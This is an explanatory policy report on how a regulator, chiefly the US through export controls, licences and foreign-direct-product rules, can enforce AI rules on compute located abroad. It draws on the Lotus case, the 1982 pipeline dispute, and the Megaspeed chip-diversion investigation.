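# Enforcing AI rules when the computing power is outside the regulator's jurisdiction

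## What a regulator can do beyond its borders

AI rules are legal duties on the people who build, run or sell AI models. A rule may require a developer to test a new model for dangerous abilities before release, report a very large training job, or keep the model away from certain customers. Many proposals would enforce these duties through compute, the computing power used to train and run models, because it comes from physical chips that a few companies design and that mostly sit in large data centers that use a lot of power. A state can still write rules for a data center that is in another country, belongs to a foreign company, or serves customers who rent it over the internet from elsewhere, but enforcing those rules is harder.

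### Training, running and how to measure both

To train a model, a developer starts with a network of adjustable numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, feeds it text or images, and corrects the numbers slightly after each batch until the network predicts well. Training the largest models takes tens of thousands of chips running for weeks or months, and the chips usually sit close together because they must constantly exchange results. Running a model, called inference, means using the finished numbers to answer a request. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the training compute, but a popular model answers many millions of requests a day. Because each request fits on one or a few servers, a developer can spread the work over many sites and countries, and anyone with a copy of the model and suitable chips can run it.

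Compute for both training and running models is growing fast. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010. Running them is now becoming more of a concern too. According to *AI chips*, a dataset from the research institute Epoch AI, capacity for running agents (models that work through long tasks on their own) grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while raw compute grew by a factor of 2.6.

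The size of a training job is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a yardstick, performs at most about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, meaning numbers stored as 16 binary digits. That is about 8.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per day. A job of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore occupy 10,000 H100s for about 117 days at full speed. Real jobs take longer because they run well below full speed.

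US export rules rate chips by a related figure, total processing performance or TPP: the peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. For the H100:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

Multiplying by bit length keeps the score about the same whichever speed a manufacturer quotes, because a chip can typically do twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones. The count leaves out sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros and doubles the advertised speed. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), the main US control on advanced chips starts at a TPP of 4,800. The H100's score is more than three times that. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's research note, lists about 60,000 for Nvidia's newer B300 and 12,000 for the 910C from the Chinese company Huawei.

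The export regulations as they stood in August 2026, in the copy on CustomsMobile, required licence applicants to add up the total processing performance (TPP) of every chip, which comes to roughly 127,000 for a server with eight H100s. That total limits how much a buyer can compute, but it doesn't show whether the buyer will use the chips to train a model, run one, or recommend videos.

### Making a rule and enforcing it

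International law separates the power to make a rule about conduct abroad from the power to enforce it there by sending inspectors, seizing machines or arresting people. The classic source is the 1927 Lotus judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. In 1926 the French steamer Lotus collided with a Turkish collier on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, Turkish police arrested the French officer of the watch, and a criminal court convicted him. France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule of international law that permitted the prosecution, while Turkey argued that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it.

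The court sided with Turkey. On enforcement, it held that a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless a treaty or custom allows it. It gave states more freedom in rule-making, leaving them "a wide measure of discretion" to apply their laws and courts to acts abroad, limited only by specific prohibitions. The court also took into account that the collision had taken effect on a Turkish ship, which it treated like Turkish soil.

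Lawyers today usually also want a positive link between the state and what it regulates. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites the Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law, an American digest of the subject, for the view that a claim of jurisdiction rests on one of several recognised principles. The two that matter most for data centres are territory, which includes conduct abroad that has substantial effects within the territory, and the nationality of the person or company concerned.

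A state can enforce its rules against a foreign person or company without acting on foreign territory if it can reach them at home. Turkey did not need to board a French ship to arrest Demons, because he had come ashore. Similarly, a regulator in Washington can order an American cloud company to keep records of a job in its Finnish data centre, and fine the company in the United States if it refuses. It may not send inspectors into the data centre unless Finland agrees. Enforcing AI rules abroad therefore depends largely on whether the company, its money or something it needs comes within the regulator's territory.

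### Three links to a foreign data centre

In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) divide sovereignty over compute into three levels: how much of it is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the vendors that supply the chips. They focus on countries that want independence, but a regulator can use the same levels to identify its links to a particular data centre.

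Territory is the strongest link to computing power, since the host state can inspect the site, cut its power or close it. Few states host much AI computing power. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the study's census of nine large cloud companies found AI chips in 132 of 225 cloud regions (clusters of connected data centres), spread over 33 countries. Of those countries, 24 had hardware for training and nine had only hardware for running models. A regulator therefore has fewer host states to deal with when enforcing a rule about training models than when enforcing one about running them.

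The second link is the operator, the company that runs a data centre or provides its cloud service. Richardson and colleagues studied 775 data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated only 18% of the projects but 48% by investment value, which the study uses as a stand-in for compute. Among projects with a reported AI purpose, the American share of value was 56%. These figures are rough because data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024 and the list mixes existing centres with planned ones. The researchers also could not identify an operator for 36% of the value, so the true American share may well be higher.

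Of the links a regulator can use, the origin of the chips covers the most computing power abroad but gives the least control over it. Nvidia supplied most of the chips in the census, and under its foreign direct product rule, the US claims control over many goods made abroad with American technology. But control is strongest before the chips are sold, because installed chips keep working whether or not the designer's government approves.

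None of these links gives a regulator control on its own. Richardson and colleagues argue that whether a legal claim produces control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between governments. The strength of each link also varies widely between countries. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) attributes nine positions in the AI supply chain to companies headquartered in Switzerland and one to activity on Swiss territory, while Vietnam's firms hold one position and its territory hosts four. The United States is unusual in being strong on all three links, and most other regulators have at most one to work with.

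### Where the compute is and who owns it

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates, as of October 2026, that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China, leaving less than a fifth for all other countries. The estimate relies heavily on customs records, which don't reliably capture smuggled goods.

Ownership of AI compute is just as concentrated as its location. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Their share is close to the share located in the United States by coincidence. The two shares cover different sets of chips, because American companies often build abroad and other companies own chips in the United States.

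Analysts express total AI computing power in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* defines the unit by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast, count as 2.3 million. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three* (Liang, 2026), using Epoch's data, put the sixty-odd largest AI data centres built or under construction in July 2026 at about 12 million H100-equivalents. That was some 27% of deployed AI compute, and three of the centres were in China. The list is incomplete, but it suggests that a regulator who watched only the largest sites would miss much of the world's AI compute.

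The owner of a chip is often not its user. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all their compute from cloud companies as of early 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to someone other than the leading laboratories. A developer and its cloud provider can thus be based in two different countries while the chips are in a third, and general controls on chips will mostly affect people who are not building frontier models.

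Figures for shares of AI compute go out of date quickly. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and at that pace some 60% of all AI compute is less than a year old. This helps a regulator that acts at the point of sale. Even if its controls miss every chip already installed, they can cover most of the stock a year later, provided the new chips come from sellers it can reach.

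### Denial and compliance

Governments use their control over compute for two easily confused purposes: to keep compute away from someone (denial) and to get a developer to follow a rule, such as testing a model before release (compliance).

US chip policy toward China mostly works by denying access to chips. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control arm of the US Commerce Department, describes the aim as undermining the ability of companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries to train advanced models on American chips, including chips they rent abroad. The policy succeeds if those companies have less computing power, but losing access to American chips does not make a Chinese laboratory test its models. The laboratory may train a smaller model or buy chips elsewhere, and be no more careful than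 before.

Compliance depends on a continuing relationship with the developer. Richardson and colleagues, building on earlier work, describe data centre operators as possible record-keepers, verifiers of what AI companies promise, and enforcers of regulations. An operator can do these jobs only for customers it still serves. A state can also use the threat of denial to support compliance, by supplying chips on condition that the buyer accepts testing and inspection. The threat stops working once the state carries it out, because a laboratory that has already lost all access to chips has no reason to bargain. A state that wants both compliance and denial has to decide which matters more for each developer.

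### Four cases

How much a regulator can do depends on the links it has. The four cases below take the United States as the regulator and run from easiest to hardest.

| Case | Host state | Owner of the centre | Chips | US links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Friendly | US company | US | Operator and chips |
| B | Third country | Local company, renting to a foreign laboratory | US | Chips |
| C | Non-cooperating | Local company | US | Chips, on paper |
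| D | Non-cooperating | Local company | Home-made | None to the centre itself |

Case A, in which an American company owns the foreign site, appears to be common, judging by the American share of foreign projects. The owner's headquarters, bank accounts and executives are within reach of American courts, so the US government can act against the company without acting at the site itself. The host country's law also applies there, so the company may receive orders from both governments.

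In case B, the data centre's owner has no obligations to the US government except the conditions attached to the chips. Satariano and Wu (2026) report in *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* that American and Chinese technology companies are putting billions of dollars into data centres in Malaysia and testing the limits of US chip restrictions. As late as April 2026, Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* described renting foreign compute to Chinese customers as generally permitted, subject to end-use restrictions and checks against sanctions lists, but the November rule now requires a licence for much of it.

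Case C covers American chips already in a non-cooperating state, one that will neither enforce the rule nor let others check compliance. Some arrived legally, such as the H20, which Nvidia designed to stay within earlier US limits. Others were smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled to China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, roughly a third of China's total compute. US law may still apply to these chips, but American officials cannot enter the country to shut them down.

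Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is an example of case D. It uses Huawei's own Ascend chips, and Epoch AI estimates that it has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The US government has no authority over the landlord or the chip vendor. Its remaining leverage is over the foreign parts and machines that chip factories need. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

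## Finding a legal basis that reaches foreign hardware

American export law can cover a server that has never been in the United States. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS runs, a seller must determine whether the EAR cover the item and, if so, whether the sale needs a licence. BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, the section on foreign-made goods, notes that many transactions in covered goods need no licence. The US government has several legal bases for covering an item or restricting a sale, which differ in how much hardware they reach, what officials have to prove and how strongly other governments object.

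### Control through the goods

Origin is the simplest basis, because officials only have to show where the item came from. Goods and technology from the United States stay under the EAR after they leave, so a foreign company may need a licence to resell them to another. But origin alone doesn't cover most AI chips, because they are made in Taiwan.

The de minimis rule extends control from American parts to the foreign products that contain them. If controlled American content makes up more than a set share of a product's value, the EAR cover the whole product. Below that threshold, the foreign maker can sell without US permission. A manufacturer can therefore avoid the controls by replacing enough American parts. To prevent this, BIS has set the threshold at zero for some sensitive goods. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes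 a zero threshold for American parts in certain foreign chipmaking machines bound for China.

The foreign direct product rule covers goods based on how they were made, even if they contain no American parts. The EAR contain several of these rules. The Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule* recounts how BIS wrote one specifically for Huawei and in 2022 used the same approach against other Chinese computing firms. BIS had already issued rules of this kind for Russia and Belarus in February 2022, within a day of the invasion of Ukraine.

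Section 734.9(h) is the version for advanced chips. A foreign-made chip can meet its production test in two ways:

- The chip is the direct product of listed technology or software that the EAR already cover, such as American chip design software.
- The chip comes from a factory that is itself the direct product of listed American technology or software, or that has a "major component" of that kind. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, and it may itself be foreign-made.

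One essential machine is therefore enough to bring a factory's advanced chips under the rule. The rule covers only listed items, mainly chips above the TPP threshold and computers that contain them.

The rule also has a destination test, which BIS has widened. The November 2024 text covered chips going to listed groups of countries, or to companies anywhere in the world with a Chinese parent. Cleary Trade Watch explains that BIS then changed the destination to "worldwide". An advanced chip that meets the production test now falls under the EAR wherever it goes, although only exports to some destinations and buyers need a licence.

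That wider scope comes from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with countries sorted into tiers, and controlled the weights of some AI models (the numbers that training produces). Allies and American AI companies objected. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, citing harm to innovation and to relations with partner countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. The rule remained in the regulations until BIS formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that BIS kept the worldwide scope of section 734.9(h).

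### Control through the buyer, the use and the people involved

The headquarters test depends on who owns the buyer. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, the test was introduced in October 2023 and requires a seller anywhere to have a licence to supply controlled chips to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. A Chinese company can't avoid the rule by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore. Officials have to prove the chain of ownership, which gets harder with each additional holding company.

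BIS restated the headquarters test in guidance on 31 May 2026, and China's commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls. Trade lawyers told the South China Morning Post that little had changed (Liu, 2026, *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*). Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that officials in Washington disagreed about whether there had been a gap, which may have let Chinese firms buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences for up to 18 months. The text of the rules supports the lawyers, since the November 2024 regulations already contained the test. But the confusion is understandable, because BIS had stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule without removing it, and companies could not tell which parts still applied.

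The headquarters test doesn't cover a Malaysian company that buys chips and rents them to a Chinese laboratory. BIS handles that case with end-use control, a licence requirement that depends on what the buyer will do with the item. Under a policy statement of May 2025, sales to data centres might need a licence if the chips would help train models for Chinese companies, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*. The November 2026 rule turned part of this into a specific control on data centres. End use is the hardest of these facts to prove, because a seller can look up a buyer's owner before the sale, but the chips are used later, in someone else's building.

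Finally, a state can limit what its own citizens and companies do abroad, whatever goods they handle. In October 2022 BIS required Americans to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. Other governments object least to this kind of rule, because it rests on nationality. It also reaches the least hardware, because a factory that loses an American engineer can hire someone else. Governments argue mainly about whether a foreign subsidiary of an American company counts as American.

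### What a seller has to know

Several of these controls apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of the destination, the buyer or the use. Lichtenbaum (2025) explains in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* that "knowledge" under the EAR includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller who suspects the truth and avoids asking can still be liable.

BIS publishes lists of red flags, warning signs that a seller has to resolve before going ahead. The May 2025 list included advice on data centres. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) mentions a recommendation to check whether a customer's site has the infrastructure for advanced servers drawing more than 10 megawatts. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* adds that a customer's refusal to answer questions may be a red flag. A senior BIS official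 said the agency would seek heavier penalties where red flags were present.

The prosecution of two people behind ALX Solutions, a Californian company, illustrates these signs. According to Morrison Foerster, prosecutors alleged that the company was formed 20 days after the licence requirement for the chips began, named freight forwarders as the final users, sold to firms with no history of using such chips, and took payment from companies that were not receiving the chips. Each of these could have an innocent explanation, but together they make it hard for anyone in the supply chain to deny being aware that a violation was highly probable.

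BIS has gone further for chip factories. Under *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) and its later amendments, a factory must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip, unless the designer has approved or authorised status or the factory can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule left factories fewer ways to rebut the presumption when the designer or its parent is in a country subject to a licence requirement.

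### One chip from California to a Chinese-owned buyer

Suppose a company in California designs a chip, a factory in Taiwan makes it, an assembler in Malaysia builds it into a server, and a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese firm buys the server.

| Step | Why the EAR apply | What decides whether a licence is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Designer sends the design files to Taiwan | American origin of the technology | Destination and recipient |
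| Factory makes the chip and ships it to Malaysia | Foreign direct product rule | Destination: Malaysia has needed a licence since 19 November 2026 |
| Assembler builds the server | Foreign direct product rule, which lists computers as well as chips | Where the server goes next, and to whom |
| Subsidiary buys the server | Foreign direct product rule | Headquarters test: the ultimate parent is Chinese. Since 19 November 2026, also the destination, because the rule covers transfers within Malaysia |

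The Bureau of Industry and Security recently introduced the licence requirement for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it considers the risk of diversion in these countries too high. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the seller reports the shipment. Before November, the chip in this example could generally have gone to a Malaysian assembler without a licence, and the bureau would have relied on the last seller to notice who owned the buyer.

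At the last step, the United States is regulating a sale between two Malaysian companies, inside Malaysia, of a server made in Taiwan and Malaysia. If the buyer were a Malaysian company with no foreign parent that planned to rent the server to a Chinese laboratory, the headquarters test would no longer apply, but the sale would still need a licence because it takes place in Malaysia. In a country without such a destination requirement, only the end-use control would apply.

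### Huawei's own chips

BIS has made a still wider claim about chips that Chinese companies design and Chinese factories make. Its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (13 May 2025) concerns a clause that forbids anyone to buy, sell, finance, store, use or service an item knowing that someone has broken the EAR in connection with it. The guidance names three Huawei chips, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, and covers other Chinese chips of similar power.

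Under section 734.9(h), the EAR probably cover the chips, because Huawei probably designed them with American software or the factory made them on machines derived from American technology. Huawei would then have needed a licence to send its design files to the factory, and the factory would have needed another to send the finished chips back. A third licence requirement applies if certain companies on the Entity List, the US list of foreign parties under special licensing rules, took part. BIS concludes that without those licences the chips were probably made illegally, and it tells anyone who wants to use them to check with the supplier that the licences exist. The only exception is for people who obtain a chip solely to analyse what it can do.

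The Commerce Department's first press statement went further than the guidance by calling the use of Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" a breach of US export controls. Within about a week, the department dropped that phrase and spoke instead of the risks of using the chips, as Bloomberg's *China Accuses US of Undermining Trade Talks With Warnings Against Huawei Chips* and Fortune (2025) reported. Beijing noted the change but still called the measure discriminatory. The legal effect changed much less than the tone. Lichtenbaum, who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, reads the guidance as settling the knowledge question for the whole industry, so that a company may be liable unless it can show that BIS authorised the chip's production. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* says the guidance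 amounts to a prohibition for Americans and foreigners alike. In early 2026, Morrison Foerster still described it as a presumption that dealings in such chips break the law.

According to Lichtenbaum, BIS officials have told industry groups in meetings that the claim extends even further, to companies that supply any part for a server containing such a chip or update software supporting one. He finds the legal basis for this unclear because neither the part nor the update is the illegally made item.

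The model for the guidance was a list of aircraft that BIS began publishing in 2022, after the planes flew into Russia in apparent violation of US controls. The list served as a warning to anyone who might service them. But a plane on an international route needs fuel and maintenance at foreign airports, while Chinese technicians can run a server in Inner Mongolia without outside help. The guidance therefore gives Washington a legal claim over data centres like Huawei's at Horinger but very little means of enforcing it. In practice, it puts pressure on buyers, banks and suppliers outside China that have something to lose in the United States.

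### The pipeline dispute of 1982

America's allies fought an earlier version of the same claim. After Poland's government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan stopped American companies from supplying equipment for a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. European manufacturers were building turbines for it with rotors from General Electric, and some already had rotors in stock. In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies making equipment under American licences, even if they had signed their contracts before any sanctions existed. *Taking Peacetime Trade Sanctions to the Limit* (Perlow, 1983) describes what followed.

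France ordered Dresser-France, the subsidiary of a Dallas company, to finish and deliver its compressors. On 26 August a ship loaded them under French police supervision, and that afternoon the Commerce Department cut Dresser-France off from all American goods and technology. Other companies soon faced similar orders, which Reagan narrowed to oil and gas equipment to limit the political damage. The commerce secretary estimated that four European firms would each lose between $75 million and $600 million in sales over three years, and that American companies would lose about $600 million. Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November and announced an agreement with the Europeans on trade with the Soviet bloc, but three hours later France said it was not a party to the agreement.

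In a formal protest, the European Community (1982) argued that goods and technology have no nationality, so their American origin gives the United States no authority over the people who hold them. It also argued that a subsidiary has the nationality of the country where it is incorporated and has its registered office, citing the International Court of Justice's Barcelona Traction judgment.

A Dutch court reached a similar result on 17 September 1982. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch subsidiary of an American company, had cited the embargo as its reason for not delivering equipment that a French buyer wanted for the Soviet Union. The case report, *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1992), lists the possible justifications at issue, including nationality, the sale's effects in the United States, and the protective principle, which lets a state act against foreign conduct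 that threatens its security. The court accepted none of them and ordered Sensor to deliver.

A foreign company's home government can order it to ignore the American rule, and its home courts may require it to fulfill its contract. The US government could still hurt Dresser-France because the company needed American supplies, and the advanced chip industry depends on such supplies much more.

The dispute is weaker as a legal precedent. Reagan relied on a statute for foreign policy controls and so gave up the national security argument, which BIS makes throughout its chip rules. Even so, Perlow notes that the protective principle traditionally covers conduct that most legal systems treat as a crime, and selling computers is not one. The other big difference is that the June 1982 rules disrupted contracts companies had already signed, whereas someone buying an Nvidia chip today can read the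 conditions first. That difference is shrinking, though, because under the November 2026 rule, data centres already serving Chinese customers on a significant scale must get a licence within 90 days or face future export restrictions. Morrison Foerster call BIS's statements about the legal status of such earlier arrangements "contestable".

### Sovereignty and substitution

The sovereignty objection has lasted because it applies most directly to the foreign direct product rule. Perlow found no accepted principle of jurisdiction that rests on the origin of goods or technical data. The European Community also argued from reciprocity that American law forbids American companies to join certain foreign boycotts, and that American courts would be unlikely to enforce a European rule of the same kind against a company in Ohio. Some governments have passed laws to counteract such US claims. The EU's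 own AI Act also reaches foreign developers when they put a model on the European market, but this gives it a territorial link that a sale between two Malaysian companies lacks.

Defenders can reply that the rule is a condition of access, since nobody has to use American design software and those who do accept its terms. The Congressional Research Service (1982) noted that since the early 1950s American sales and licences of technology abroad had required a clause in which the buyer agreed to follow US rules on resale. The European Community answered that a private contract cannot give a state powers that international law denies it. The Community's legal argument is strong, but a factory that depends on American tools will usually follow the conditions anyway, unless its own government orders it not to.

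The second objection is that such claims lead foreigners to do without American technology. Perlow quotes George Ball, a US under secretary of state in the 1960s, on an earlier attempt to block West German sales of wide pipe to the Soviet Union. Ball said the Soviet ambassador thanked him a year or two later because the embargo had forced the Soviets to build their own pipe mills. In 1982 a Leningrad plant was reportedly already developing rotors to replace General Electric's.

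Chips are much harder to copy than pipe, as Huawei's small share of world output suggests. A foreign manufacturer can also escape an ordinary de minimis rule by replacing some American parts, whereas to escape the foreign direct product rule it must replace every listed tool and program that brings its product within the rule. China has reason to attempt the full replacement anyway, because it has already lost legal access to the best chips. Chipmakers in allied countries have much less reason to try while they can still buy American tools and sell to most of the world without a licence, but each new licence requirement on those sales gives them a little more.

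## Licensing chip exports and tracing diverted chips

BIS applies its legal claims over chips day to day through export licences. A licence permits an exporter to send a stated quantity of an item to a named buyer for a stated use. Where the rules require a licence, shipping without one is an offence, whatever the buyer later does with the chips.

### From application to inspection

The exporter first has to classify the item. Advanced AI chips fall under classification number 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. Nvidia's H200, for example, has more memory than the H100 but the same processor, so it has the same total processing performance (TPP) and also falls under 3A090.

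The exporter then checks the destination, the location of the buyer's headquarters and the intended use against the rules. If any of them means a licence is required and no exception applies, the exporter files an application with BIS. The application names everyone in the deal, from freight agents to the final user, and states the quantity, value and purpose.

BIS shares most applications with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which normally have 30 days to object. Disputes go to a committee of officials and can reach the president. Under the regulations, reviewers start by presuming approval for some sales and denial for others, and they review the rest case by case with no presumption either way. A licence usually lasts four years, and BIS can attach conditions to it or revoke it.

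After shipment, the exporter must keep records for five years and may have to report deliveries. BIS can also carry out end-use checks, in which officials visit the buyer. They sometimes visit before BIS decides on a licence, to check that the buyer is real, and sometimes after delivery, to check where the goods are, who has them and whether they match the export papers. Officials need the host government's agreement and usually the company's, but BIS can refuse future licences to a company that turns them away.

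These measures work best on companies that want to keep buying openly. Smugglers don't apply for licences, so BIS has to find them through informants, trade data, sellers' records or site visits that reveal missing chips.

### Conditions that reach a foreign operator

Until January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumptively denied licences to export chips of the H200's class to China. It then moved to case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, but the newer B300 has a TPP far above the limit.

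An applicant must also have a laboratory in the United States test the chips to confirm their performance. For each product, the total computing power sold to China may not exceed half the total sold to American customers. The buyer must have security procedures and screen its own customers, so that it doesn't provide computing power to users the rules exclude.

The last condition matters most to a regulator who wants compliance, because it gives a foreign company a continuing duty toward people the exporter never deals with. BIS had already tried a version of this in 2024 with an approval scheme for foreign data centres. Approved operators could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment if they accepted security standards, regular reports and on-site reviews.

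A licence could impose safety duties in the same way. It might require the operator to report very large training jobs, protect the weights of the models it stores, or refuse to host a developer who has not tested a model for dangerous abilities. So far, the conditions on chip licences have mostly been security conditions about where the chips are and who uses them. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, authorises controls for national security and foreign policy reasons. BIS could plausibly use those reasons to defend a duty to test models for help with weapons or cyberattacks, but it would find a duty to test for bias in hiring, for example, harder to defend.

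Licence conditions are easier to enforce when chips are delivered in stages. Suppose a Malaysian operator wants 10,000 chips. If BIS licenses all of them at once, the operator has little to lose after delivery except spare parts and future orders. If BIS licenses four batches of 2,500 and inspects the site before each new batch, an operator that breaks a condition after the first batch loses three quarters of its order. Staged licences suit a fast-growing market, where most operators will want more and better chips within a year or two, but they require many more inspectors.

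Even a well-designed license condition binds the data center operator more firmly than the developer who rents computing power from it. The operator can refuse service or hand over records, but it may not be able to tell what a customer is training.

### What may be sold where

The rules now differ by destination, by type of chip and by the nationality of the buyer's parent company.

| Destination and buyer | Position on 5 December 2026 |
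|---|---|
| China, H200-class chips | Licence needed; BIS decides case by case |
| China, Blackwell-class chips | Restrictions in force keep these chips out |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, buyer with a US headquarters or US ultimate parent | No licence under the new country rule, but the seller must report |
| The same five countries, other buyers | Licence needed |
| Most countries in groups D:1 and D:4, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | Licence needed |
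| Most other countries, such as Germany and Japan | No licence for the destination alone |

The headquarters test and the end-use controls still apply everywhere.

The main advantage of the five-country licence is that it is easy to enforce. Officials only have to show that the chips went to Malaysia without a licence and that no exemption applied. They no longer have to prove who ultimately owns a Malaysian buyer or what the seller knew about the buyer's plans. BIS can also examine the buyer before the sale instead of years afterwards.

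The exemption for American buyers covers companies the US government can already punish at home. According to Morrison Foerster, the exemption depends on where the end user or final recipient is headquartered, and the exporter or other party transferring the chips must file the report. The exemption gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage, since a Malaysian competitor must wait for a licence it might not get. Governments in the region have reason to resent that, particularly if they hoped to build up local providers.

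Diverters can respond by moving to a sixth country, so the Bureau of Industry and Security gave the commerce secretary power to add destinations after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. It also threatened consequences for countries that tolerate evasion. The interim final rule took effect before the public could comment. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that the Commerce Department relied on the 2018 statute to skip the usual notice period. The 60-day comment period ends on 18 January 2027, so the details may still change.

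### The AI Overwatch Act

An agency can loosen a rule as quickly as it can tighten one, as the change on H200s showed. The AI Overwatch Act would limit the executive's discretion by barring Nvidia and other chipmakers from selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Current policy allows case-by-case sales of the H200, which is a generation older. An earlier House version of the Act would also have let Congress block individual chip licences, much as it can block arms sales.

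The bill has not become law. In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got it into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding a group of chip bills to the final package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed, and that they expected to release the text within days. Both chambers must still pass that text, and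 the president must sign it.

Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measure has a good chance of passing. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026), a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, expects Congress to pass it by the end of the year, along with two other export-control measures. One of them, the MATCH Act, would tighten controls on chipmaking machines. McGuire thinks the main value of the Overwatch Act is that it would prevent the administration from reversing course.

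The ban's certainty is a drawback for anyone who cares more about getting Chinese laboratories to comply with AI rules than about denying them chips. While the ban lasts, BIS could not offer a Chinese laboratory Blackwell chips in exchange for inspections or model testing, even if the laboratory were willing. How much this matters depends on how likely such a deal was. Congress evidently thinks the greater danger is that a president would trade the chips for something else.

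A ban on direct sales does not by itself stop chips from reaching China through other countries. The largest case of suspected diversion so far involves a buyer that was not formally Chinese.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International is a Singapore company that rents out AI computing power. Authorities in the United States and Singapore are investigating it, and no court has found that it diverted chips to China.

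Megaspeed was incorporated in Singapore in 2015 as 7Road International, according to *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). In March 2023 it took its current name and passed to a holding company, Huang Le Limited. Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang, is a Hong Kong resident who later became Megaspeed's chief executive. In November 2023 a newly formed Singapore company, Swiftdata, became Megaspeed's sole owner.

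The last transfer came about three weeks after BIS introduced the headquarters test. Four days after the transfer, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud partner, according to New York Times reporting that McGuire summarises. McGuire adds that Megaspeed then had no customers and no experience of running data centres. It ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash and $33 million in assets. It still won billions of dollars in financing and a commitment from the Chinese technology company Alibaba to become its main customer. Suppliers could then ship chips to Megaspeed without a licence because it was formally a Singaporean company.

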